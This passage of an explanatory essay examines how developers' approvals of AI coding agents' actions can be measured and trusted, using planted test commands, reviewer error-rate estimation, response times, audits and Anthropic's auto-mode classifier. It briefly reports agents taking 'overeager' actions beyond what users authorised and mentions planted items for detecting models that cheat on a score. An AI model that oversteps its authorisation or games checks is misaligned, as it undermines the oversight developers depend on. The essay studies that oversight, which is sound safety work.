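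Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million cabin-baggage tests taken by 728 screeners over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. The table shows how many tests each screener needed.

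| Reliability | Tests needed, first half-year | Tests needed, last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

In the last half-year, no screener took the 728 tests needed. That number had risen because average scores had risen, until most screeners were again close to the maximum. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so most would have been familiar to anyone who had worked there for a while.

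TIP scores predict how well screeners detect real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 tests, and the odds of finding one were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score. But TIP scores were higher than covert test scores, so a screener who detects 90% of the fictional items probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones.

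Some fictional items are easy to detect because they look fake. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is lined up. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners 600 TIP images, about one in six of which contained such an artefact. Odd angles made items easier to detect, but the researchers estimate that removing them would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. They found no clear effect from items that seemed to pass through others. Screeners say they sometimes spot an item because it looks fake, but this seems to have inflated scores only slightly at this airport.

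### Do planted tests make people more alert?

If people miss threats because they are rare, planting fake ones might help them find the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, the students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted targets and 75.6% with them, and false alarms stayed rare.

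The benefit depended on which targets the tests contained. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently planted target, which may explain the difference. The tests also helped without feedback, so Becker and colleagues think they work mainly by making a target seem more common. Feedback still raised accuracy, and the tests clearly helped students find the less frequently planted target only when students received feedback.

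Chen and Howe had less success with simulated breast screening. In the standard procedure, two people viewed every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person viewed each image, and the time saved was used for planted tests, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the tumours looked realistic, people found more of them under the alternative, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%. People had become more willing to report a tumour without getting better at recognising one. The review rules may have contributed, because a second reviewer looked again at anything the first had rejected.

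The two studies' results are consistent if planted tests help most when a target is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. The clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment seem to be targets of this kind. For a request that is hard to judge, such as sending a file that might contain private data, planted tests might mostly produce more refusals. Both studies used mainly students, but Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than those that hadn't. Those airports may also have differed in other ways.

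### Planting a bad request among an agent's prompts

A coding agent could run similar tests by occasionally showing a dangerous command that the agent never proposed. Anthropic did this once for each of 1,053 testers by swapping the text of a prompt. Doing it routinely, on people's own projects, would take more care.

The planted command must never run, whatever the developer answers. If it replaces the text of a real request, the real command mustn't run either, because the developer hasn't seen it. The software should reveal the test and then show the real request, as TIP shows the bag again without the weapon. The software must also keep the answer out of every record in which approvals count as evidence. Otherwise, a developer who chose "don't ask again" on a planted command could create a permanent rule allowing it, and an agent could lose trust over a command it never proposed. If the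 record is used for training, an approved test could reward a dangerous action.

A planted command must also fit the work in progress. A request to delete a customer database would look as fake in a project with no database as a bomb passing through a shoe. Text is in some ways easier to forge than an X-ray image, but developers know what they asked the agent to do, so they may notice a command that doesn't follow from the task. The tests also need variety. If the results with letters apply here, tests that contain only file deletions would do little to help people notice a command that leaks a password. The 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected would be a good source of examples.

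Some dangers can't be planted in a prompt. A request to run `cargo build` looks the same whether or not the build will run a malicious component, so a missed test would show that the prompt was uninformative, not that the reviewer was careless. Putting a harmless imitation of the malicious component in a project and checking whether anyone finds it before building would be the closest equivalent to an airport's covert test. It would test the prompt, the agent and the reviewer together.

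Finally, the software has to reveal each test as soon as the developer answers. Otherwise, a developer who refused one might waste time investigating an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one who approved it would learn nothing. The message shown after a developer refuses a real command also needs care. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item. A developer who learns that the refused command wasn't a test could likewise assume it is safe and approve it the second time.

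Tests add to the number of prompts, which may already be too high. At one test per 50 prompts, a rate similar to that at airports, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see two more. That is a small burden for measuring the catch rate, but improving it may take more tests. In the experiment that raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, a quarter of all the displays were planted tests, and few developers would put up with that. However, if only one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, even one test per 50 prompts makes dangerous requests seem about 20 times as common. It is unclear whether that would be enough to keep people alert.

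### How many tests a score needs

Suppose a developer catches 3 of 20 planted commands. The best estimate of the catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With a false-refusal rate of 3%, the developer's approvals could have a likelihood ratio anywhere from 0.64 to about 1. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of 15% would take roughly 200 tests. At two tests a day, that is 100 working days, and the developer's habits and the agent may both have changed by then.

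Detecting a large difference takes much less data. A reviewer who catches 80% of test items would miss any given three in a row only 0.8% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% would miss all three 64% of the time. A system that reacted to any run of three misses would flag the weaker reviewer after about four tests on average and the stronger one after about 155. It would sometimes flag a careful person, so the reaction should be mild.

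Repeated tests could also show whether Anthropic's testers all had the same small chance of noticing a dangerous command or whether a minority noticed reliably and the rest did not. If each of the 1,053 testers took a second, independent test, about 19 would catch both commands under the first explanation and about 143 under the second.

Pooling developers' results gives a more precise catch rate for the team. If 50 developers take 20 tests each and catch 15% overall, the interval is about 13% to 17%, provided they all have the same catch rate. If each developer catches either everything or nothing, there are only 50 independent results, and the interval widens to about 5% to 25%. A pooled score can show that a prompt design isn't working or that people catch less late in the day, but it can't show which developer's approvals to trust.

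One objection to planted tests is that they are workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the data to judge workers' performance, and that people may start working for the score. A small number of tests is also an unreliable measure of individual performance. At the airport's average, 20 tests would have a reliability of only about 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation between scores would be due to chance. Developers may differ more than screeners do, which would make the scores more reliable, but disciplining someone over 20 tests would still be hard to justify.

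An employer could get most of the benefit from pooled results and show individual scores only to the developers themselves. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a similar suggestion that companies occasionally insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers find them and share the results anonymously. The tests also needn't be secret. Airport screeners know about TIP, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted tumours because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

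### Acting on a low catch rate

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and, when a reviewer misses one, responding with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. They don't test the idea. Anthropic measured a catch rate this way but didn't use it to decide which approvals to trust. It is unclear whether any agent product yet uses catch rates for that purpose.

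Breaks help only with fatigue, and most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session. Pausing reviewers after every miss would therefore stop most of them almost immediately, and many would probably do no better after the break. Changing reviewers helps only if the next person has a higher catch rate. When most of a team misses the tests from the start, the employer has more reason to change the prompts than to change the reviewers.

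A miss can also have an innocent explanation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends treating a triggered planted item as an alarm, not as proof that an AI model cheated, because an ambiguous item or an unrelated bug can produce the same result. A developer may also approve a planted command to delete a folder because they know the folder is disposable. Trying out the tests on experts with plenty of time would remove some of these cases.

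Withholding approvals from training may be the most useful response, because it doesn't require anyone to become more attentive. Suppose 11.5% of reviewers are attentive and catch 80% of planted tests, while the rest catch 5%, for an overall catch rate of about 13.6%. If a company trains only on approvals from reviewers who caught their most recent test, about two-thirds of those approvals come from attentive reviewers, well above the 39% at which the correct answer overtook the fluent wrong one in the earlier reward-model example. The company would discard about 86% of its approvals, but more data would not have corrected the errors in them.

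This filter works only if reviewers stay attentive long enough that catching a test indicates care on the approvals around it. If everyone notices 13.6% of dangerous commands at random, people who caught their last test are no more careful than anyone else, and the company discards most of its data without improving what remains. The filter would also favour a reviewer who refuses everything, so the company should plant some known harmless requests as well. Using the measured rates to correct the data statistically would waste less of it.

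Planted tests may also make people more vigilant, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate for approvals given without tests. This matters most if a company tests for a week and applies the result to a year of approvals, since with continued testing the extra vigilance applies to real requests too. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of common targets wears off within a few dozen images. Planted tests may also be easier to catch than real threats, as they were at the airport, which would also make the estimate too high. A company that measured a catch rate of 15% could therefore be fairly confident that its approvals from before the tests were no better, but one that measured 80% couldn't assume that its older approvals were as good.

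## Estimating reviewer quality from labels and response times

Planted tests measure a catch rate directly, but someone has to know in advance which requests are bad. Researchers in two other fields have long had to discount careless answers. Companies that pay crowds to label images or text often have no correct labels to check them against, so researchers there mostly compare people's answers with each other. Schools that give low-stakes exams, which have little effect on grades, expect some students to click through without reading, so researchers often look at how quickly students answer.

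### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The standard method for comparing answers comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each person who recorded a fact about a patient got it wrong, even when nobody knew the truth. This looks circular, because you need the true answers to know who makes mistakes, and you need to know who makes mistakes to work out the true answers. The Dawid–Skene method starts with a rough guess and improves both estimates in turn. Applied to approvals, it works like this:

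1. For each request $i$, guess the probability $\mu_i$ that it is bad. The share of reviewers who refused it is a common starting point.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate each reviewer's catch rate and false-refusal rate. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when reviewer $j$ refused request $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$c_j=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad f_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}.$$

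3. Treat those rates as correct and estimate each request again. Start with the odds implied by the average of the $\mu_i$, then multiply by the likelihood ratio of each reviewer's verdict.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example, four people each review the same 1,200 requests, of which 200 are bad. Reviewers A and B each catch 80% of the bad requests, C catches 50%, and all three wrongly refuse 10% of the good ones. D approves everything. The algorithm receives only the votes.

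| Who refused | Requests | Chance of being bad, first guess | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 65 | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| A and B | 73 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| C and either A or B | 50 | 50% | 63% | 64% |
| Only A or only B | 194 | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| Only C | 85 | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| Nobody | 733 | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |

After the first round, the estimated catch rate is 68% for A and B, 53% for C and zero for D. With more rounds, the estimates settle at the true values. A refusal by A or B then counts for more than one by C, and D's approvals have no effect. If the system refused only the requests that more than half of the reviewers refused, it would stop 64 of the 200 bad requests. If it refused every request with a final estimated probability of being bad above 50%, it would stop 160, along with 28 harmless ones.

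The estimates are exactly right because the invented votes fit the method's assumptions exactly. The main one, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that reviewers' answers are independent once you know the truth about the item. For example, if A misses a bad request, B is no more likely to miss it. This is rarely quite true, though the same paper calls the method a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing.

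### A score for people who don't look

Crowdsourcing researchers call someone who assigns labels without regard to the item a *spammer*. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, give each person a score,

$$S = (\text{catch rate} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2,$$

where specificity is the share of good items that the person correctly passes, or 1 minus the false-refusal rate. The score is therefore just $(c-f)^2$, the square of the quantity $J$ that determined whether training on a reviewer's verdicts helped or hurt.

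A perfect reviewer scores 1, and the attentive reviewer from the first section, with $c$ at 80% and $f$ at 5%, scores 0.56. Someone who approves everything scores 0, because $c$ and $f$ are both 0. Someone who refuses 5% of requests at random also scores 0, because both rates are 5%. The average tester in Anthropic's coding experiment would score about 0.01, assuming a false-refusal rate of 3%. Because the difference is squared, a person who consistently gives the wrong answer also scores well. This is deliberate, since a system that detects such a person can reverse their answers.

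Accuracy would be a much worse measure, because a company that rewarded it would favor rubber-stampers over attentive reviewers. If 2% of requests are bad, a person who approves everything is right 98% of the time, while the attentive reviewer is right only 94.7% of the time because of the false refusals.

Raykar and Yu also built the score into an algorithm that removes spammers while it estimates the labels. It treats each person as a spammer until the data provide evidence otherwise. In their experiments, it did at least as well as earlier methods while relying on far fewer people. A similar default seems sensible for approvals, since so many are empty.

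### When most reviewers approve everything

A simpler approach gives reviewers more weight the more often they agree with the majority, which works badly if most reviewers approve requests without reading them. Suppose one careful reviewer refuses 20 of 100 requests and four careless ones approve all 100. The careless reviewers agree with the majority every time and the careful one only 80% of the time, so the careful reviewer gets the least weight.

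The Dawid–Skene method doesn't help in this case. It starts by giving each of the 20 refused requests a 20% chance of being bad, because one reviewer in five refused it. From that, it estimates that the careful reviewer catches 100% of bad requests and wrongly refuses about 17% of good ones, and those rates give exactly 20% again. If nine people approved everything instead of four, the estimate would start at 10% and stay there. In both cases, the estimate reflects only the number of careless reviewers in the group.

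The method needs enough people whose verdicts are informative. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that two independent observers aren't enough to estimate error rates, but three are. Someone who approves everything doesn't count toward the three, because their answers never vary. In the example with 1,200 requests, D does no harm because A, B and C pay some attention, and adding more people like D would change only the first guess. If C also stopped paying attention, A and B wouldn't provide enough information, even though four people would still be voting.

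*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests the two approaches in a simulation of people labelling retail products for price statistics. Under one approach, labellers gained weight by agreeing with the consensus, up to a maximum of 2.0. Both experts and mediocre labellers typically reached the maximum, so the weights stopped distinguishing between them. The other approach, the Dawid–Skene method, was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Its lead grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when labellers missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as rubber-stampers do. But the simulated labellers made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes.

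Real reviewers often make the same mistakes for the same reason. When a prompt shows only `cargo build`, everyone may approve it whether or not the project contains malware, and the algorithm would treat that agreement as strong evidence that the build is safe. Reviewers can also agree because they all judge commands by how frightening they look. If everyone refuses commands that contain `rm`, which deletes files, and approves everything else, the algorithm will sort requests by whether they contain `rm` and rate every reviewer as excellent.

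Rewarding people for agreement makes this worse. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied schemes that reward people when their reports match those of others, mainly using the example of students grading each other's essays. If every student grades on features visible at a glance, such as length or spelling mistakes, they all earn the reward without reading the essays. Gao et al. prove that no scheme based only on people's reports can guarantee that honest, careful grading always earns the highest reward. For developers approving an agent's commands, the easiest way to agree would be for everyone to approve every command.

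### One reviewer per request

Coding agents usually ask one person about each action, so there are no votes to compare. A company could send some requests to three people, but the work would have to wait for all of them, and each person would receive more prompts.

When each item has only one reviewer, a trained model can sometimes stand in for the others. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) describes a method for images that have only one label each. It trains a model on all the labels, rates each worker by how often they disagree with the model, and then retrains the model with more weight on the better workers. This works because the model learns what most cats look like from many workers, so a worker who labels cats as dogs will tend to disagree with it. If workers are good enough, it is better to label many items once than fewer items several times.

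A model trained on approvals would learn that people approve nearly everything. A developer who approves everything would agree with it almost perfectly, and so would be rated above one who refuses a dangerous command. Singh and colleagues faced the same circularity when they rated clinicians by how well a model predicted their decisions. A model is useful as a second opinion only if most of the labels it learned from were informative.

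Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around the problem by changing the question. Some chatbots occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

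$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is 1 for someone who always pays attention and 0 for someone who picks at random. For one pair of models, $\mu$ was 0.74, so over 50 comparisons an attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and a user picking at random would do so about 25 times. The method doesn't require knowing which answer was better in a particular case.

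Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users, each making 50 choices, and trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. With the 0.74 pair, this model beat the original in 64% of comparisons, compared with 60% for a model trained on everyone's choices. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users were equally likely to pick either one. The company also needs a separate estimate of $\mu$, because a fully attentive user facing models with a $\mu$ of 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 facing models with a $\mu$ of 1.

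A coding agent could use this for plans by occasionally offering two, written by different models. It would be harder to use for commands, since an agent normally proposes only one. Users who choose by appearance might seem attentive, because a stronger model usually writes better prose as well as better plans.

### Checking whether people agree with themselves

If there is no second reviewer, a company can ask the same person the same question twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for people paid to compare model answers. In its model, a careless person chooses at random and so gives the same answer to a repeated question half the time, while a careful person nearly always does. Repeating questions also avoids penalising someone for unusual tastes.

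Checking whether reviewers answer repeated requests consistently can detect those who answer at random, but not those who rubber-stamp. A person who approves everything gives the same answer every time and would score as perfectly attentive. A careful developer might score lower, because they could reasonably approve a command on Monday and refuse it on Thursday after the project has changed. Careless answers are often random when a question has two balanced options, but approving is the easy way to dismiss an approval prompt.

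Inconsistency can still reveal something about people who vary their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of people's ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found that one person had rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

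For a reward model, the more important finding is that raters who contradicted themselves more also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were harmless noise, removing those raters should have changed far fewer verdicts in any consistent direction. The researchers don't know whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. Some people have no settled view on a question until someone asks it, and the researchers don't think inattention explains all the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves.

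Working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained stress may prefer different answers than they otherwise would. If a whole team were under the same stress, its members would keep agreeing with each other, so agreement checks would miss the change. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet. The equivalent for permission prompts would be a whole team rushing to meet the same deadline.

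### Rapid guesses in exams

Unlike crowdsourcing companies, exam researchers know the right answers, but they can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the student didn't know or didn't try. They can ask students how hard they tried or look for odd patterns in the answers, though *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* notes that response times have become especially popular. Computers record them automatically, and researchers can use them to identify individual careless answers. Identifying individual careless approvals would be useful too, because a reviewer's catch rate averages over times when they are alert and times when they aren't.

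Researchers usually set a time threshold for each question and classify any faster answer as a *rapid guess*. One common threshold, described in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, is 10% of the average time people spend on the question, or 10 seconds if that is shorter. Researchers also use 15% or 20%. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* explains that a higher threshold catches more careless answers but also misclassifies more careful ones. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, the 10% rule gave thresholds of about 2 to 5 seconds, with a median of 3.

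Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced a way to use these classifications called the *effort-moderated model*. In simplified form, it gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = F\, g(\theta) + (1-F)\,\frac{1}{h}.$$

$F$ is 1 if the student took longer than the threshold and 0 if not, $\theta$ is the student's ability, $g$ is a curve that rises with ability, and $h$ is the number of options. For a slow answer, the model works like an ordinary exam model. A rapid answer to a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right, whatever the student's ability. It therefore provides no information about ability, and the model effectively excludes it instead of marking it wrong.

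Wise and DeMars tested the model on one real and one simulated dataset that contained rapid guesses. It fitted the data better than the standard model, and its ability estimates agreed better with other measures of ability.

The equivalent for approvals would be to give a rapid verdict a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent could still go ahead, but the approval wouldn't raise its trust score or count as a reward in training. If a developer approved ten edits and took less than a second over six of them, the system would learn only from the other four. This seems clearly better than counting all ten, and it needs no second reviewer or planted test.

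### Fast experts and absent developers

Setting the threshold is harder for approvals. With the median decision times from Hossain and colleagues' study, the 10% rule would give thresholds of roughly 1.6 seconds for the shortest prompt and 3.3 seconds for the most informative one. But those times come from an experiment. If developers at work average two seconds per prompt, the rule sets the threshold at 0.2 seconds and classifies almost nothing as careless. The 10% rule, like agreement, depends on most people making an effort. A company would do better to time a few people reading carefully and base the threshold on their times.

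Even with a good threshold, a fast approval may be careful. A developer who has seen `npm test` two hundred times can recognise it in under a second, and reading it again wouldn't help. By contrast, an exam question is usually new to the student, so an answer given before anyone could have read the question is much stronger evidence of guessing.

Slow answers are even harder to interpret. The developer may have been reading, getting lunch, or working in another window. *Identifying quality responses using an analysis of response times* warns that even in exams, a slower answer may not mean the person was fully engaged. People can also spend plenty of time and still be wrong, as the programming evaluators were in the study by Wen and colleagues.

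An invented example shows how much a time cutoff might still help. Suppose 30 of the developer's 100 approvals are careful and 70 are careless. The developer gives 42 of the careless approvals in under two seconds, as well as 6 careful ones for familiar commands. Discarding everything under two seconds leaves 24 careful approvals and 28 careless ones that were slow for some other reason. The careful share rises from 30% to 46%, which passes the 39% threshold in the earlier reward-model example, though more than half of the remaining approvals are still careless.

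The software could measure review time better by stopping the clock when the developer switches to another window, and by comparing the time with the length of the command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at how review times change. Attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if people spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These comparisons are fairer to fast readers than a fixed threshold because they compare each person's reviews with their own other reviews.

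Time thresholds would still be easy to game. If developers learned that approvals under two seconds didn't count, and that the agent would keep asking until it had enough slower ones, they would wait two seconds before clicking. A time threshold therefore works best when it has no consequences for the reviewer.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a company has measured its reviewers' catch rate and false-refusal rate, perhaps with planted tests. It can then try to correct its totals instead of discarding approvals. Epidemiologists do this with the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If reviewers refuse a share $r$ of all requests, that share consists of the bad requests they caught and the good ones they wrongly refused, so $r = cb + f(1-b)$. Solving for the share of requests that are bad gives

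$$b = \frac{r-f}{c-f}.$$

The attentive reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false-refusal rate of 5%, so a refusal rate of 6.5% gives $b = 0.015/0.75$, or 2%. This is correct even though the reviewer made mistakes in both directions.

With the testers' catch rate of 13.6% and a false-refusal rate of 3%, the denominator is only 0.106, so each percentage point of error in the refusal rate moves the estimated share of bad requests by about nine points. The estimate is 0% at a refusal rate of 3%, 9.4% at 4%, and 18.9% at 5%. At 2%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a share.

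More data reduces the random error, but it takes an enormous amount. If 2% of requests are really bad, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 4,200 verdicts from attentive reviewers and about 106,000 from reviewers like the testers. (Both figures are for a 95% confidence interval and assume independent verdicts.)

More data cannot correct the error introduced by a wrong false-refusal rate. With a refusal rate of 3%, the estimate is zero if reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of good requests, 8.6% if they wrongly refuse 2%, and 15.9% if they wrongly refuse 1%. The 3% false-refusal rate used here assumes that dangerous commands are rare among Claude Code users, so applying it to those users' 3% refusal rate only reproduces that assumption.

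Companies can apply the same correction to individual verdicts before training on them. For the average to be correct for both good and bad requests, each refusal would count as 9.15 units of badness and each approval as −0.28. A model trained this way would learn mostly from a few heavily weighted refusals, many of them mistaken. The correction also assumes that reviewers catch every kind of bad request equally often. If they catch 40% of deletions and almost no data leaks, using an average catch rate would make deletions look too common and leaks too rare.

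Even a perfect correction can only estimate how many bad requests were approved. If 20 of 1,000 requests are bad and reviewers catch 13.6% of those 20, they approve about 17 bad requests. Identifying those 17 would take information that the reviewers never recorded, because they didn't notice anything wrong with the requests.

### Treating only refusals as labels

A company can avoid trusting approvals by treating approved requests as if nobody had reviewed them. This is called *positive-unlabelled learning*. "Positive" here means bad, because the model is trained to detect bad requests. Refused requests are the labelled examples, and approved requests are an unlabelled mixture of good and bad.

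In the simplest version, the company trains a model to predict which requests people refuse, then divides its prediction by the catch rate to account for the bad commands that people approved. If people refuse 6.8% of a certain kind of command and their catch rate is 13.6%, about half of those commands are bad. Without this correction, the model would rate the same kind of command 93.2% safe.

This version makes three assumptions:

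- Everything people refuse is bad.
- The bad requests they refuse are a random sample of all the bad ones.
- The company knows the catch rate, or can estimate it.

The first assumption is badly wrong for permission prompts. If 1% of all commands were dangerous, more than 95% of the commands Anthropic's testers refuse would be harmless, by the earlier calculation. Dividing by the catch rate makes the problem worse, because an ordinary command that people refuse 3% of the time would appear to have a 22% chance of being dangerous.

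Asking developers why they refused would help a lot. The company could then train only on refusals that cite a danger, such as "this would delete my data", and leave out matters of taste, such as "use a different library". A developer who has just refused a request has usually stopped to think about it, so one extra question seems reasonable to ask. The catch rate in the formula would then have to be the share of dangerous requests that people both refuse and describe as dangerous.

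The second assumption is harder to repair. Reviewers catch the dangers they can see, so a model trained on their refusals would learn to recognise obvious deletions but not a malicious component hidden behind `cargo build`. If nobody has ever refused a certain kind of bad request, the model will predict a chance of refusal close to zero, and dividing that by the catch rate still gives a number close to zero. Positive-unlabelled learning usefully stops approvals from counting as proof of safety, but it can't find dangers that reviewers never notice.

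### Reviewing a random sample carefully

The other approach is to collect some trustworthy new labels. The company gives a random sample of past requests to people with enough time, expertise and information to judge them properly, then uses their verdicts in place of the original clicks.

The sample doesn't have to be uniform. Suppose an agent has taken 10,000 approved actions, of which 9,500 were routine and 500 were sensitive, such as deleting files or sending data. Experts review 1% of the routine actions and 40% of the sensitive ones, 295 in total, and find one bad routine action and ten bad sensitive ones. Dividing 11 by 295 would put the share of bad actions at 3.7%, which is far too high because sensitive actions are overrepresented in the sample.

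The remedy is to weight each reviewed action by one divided by its chance of selection. Each reviewed routine action then represents 100 actions, and each reviewed sensitive action represents 2.5. The estimated number of bad actions is $1 \times 100 + 10 \times 2.5 = 125$, or 1.25% of the total. The company can use the same weights in training so that the model learns from a representative mix of the agent's actions.

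Most of that estimate comes from one routine action the experts found. If they had happened to find none, the total would have been 25, and if they had found two, it would have been 225. Rare problems are hard to measure this way. If a company reviews 300 randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of all actions are bad.

Weighting works if every action had some chance of selection and the company knows that chance. A company that lets reviewers pick the actions that look interesting, or leaves out a project because its logs are inconvenient, has no valid weights for the actions it missed. The experts also need to see what the original reviewer should have seen. If a script has changed or a file has been deleted, a careful person may no longer be able to judge the action, so the system should save a copy of the relevant files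 and the full log when the action happens.

Finally, the experts have to be accurate, though not perfect. Walter and Irwig warn that treating a senior clinician's diagnosis as free of error biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. If the experts miss the same hidden malware as the original reviewer, the audit will count that approval as correct. But if they catch 80% of bad actions and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen correction is 0.79, and a one-point error in the share they flag changes the estimate by only about 1.3 points.

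A careful audit needs far fewer verdicts than a corrected approval log. If 2% of requests are bad, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 750 perfect reviews, compared with 106,000 verdicts from reviewers like Anthropic's testers. At five minutes each, 750 reviews would take about 63 hours, which is a lot for one developer but little for a company about to train a model on millions of clicks.

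Judging individual reviewers this way takes more expert time. Liu and colleagues calculated that assessing the people who compare model answers would take 100 to 500 expert reviews per person in three of the datasets they studied. If each person produces 1,000 comparisons a week, weekly checks could take so much of an expert's time that the company might as well have the expert do the comparisons. The number was much smaller in a fourth dataset, where one answer was usually clearly better. Clearly dangerous commands are probably more like the fourth dataset, but they are rare, so a random sample of one developer's approvals may contain none. Planted items, which labelling companies call *golden questions*, are more efficient for these rare cases. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use them to motivate the people who compare model answers.

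Audits may also improve the original reviews. Gao and colleagues studied a scheme that occasionally compares a grader's verdict with a trusted evaluator's and gives a fixed reward the rest of the time. They had used such a system for students' peer grading in a large class over three years, with teaching assistants as the trusted evaluators. They found that the scheme gives people a stronger reason to be careful than rewarding agreement between graders does, and that it needs fewer trusted verdicts than schemes that combine comparisons with rewards for agreement. Developers aren't paid per approval, so the incentive would have to take another form, such as showing them privately which of their approvals an expert would have refused.

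## Asking people less often, or asking a classifier instead

Filtering and auditing can limit the damage from empty approvals, but people still have to answer the prompts. Designers can also ask people less often, let a model answer most requests, or change what the remaining prompts show. Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on a model to answer requests, and Anthropic has described it in enough detail to trace how it handles one.

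### How a request passes through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. Claude might read some files, edit a list in the project and then delete branches from a shared server. Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, handles these steps differently:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's narrower saved rules allow.
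2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can inspect them later with version control.
3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, reads the user's messages and Claude's actions and gives a one-word verdict. If it finds no problem, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the material and reasons step by step before deciding.

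In the branch example, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier doesn't see the contents of files that Claude reads or the results of its searches, which makes it harder for an attacker to mislead the classifier with planted instructions. Anthropic also found that the classifier performed worse when given this material and Claude's own messages. But if Claude cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that name in a list or made it up.

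### What the reasoning step costs

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 52 real *overeager* actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The likelihood ratios below come from the results for ordinary and overeager actions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented leaks missed | LR of an approval | LR of a refusal |
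|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 0.07 | 11 |
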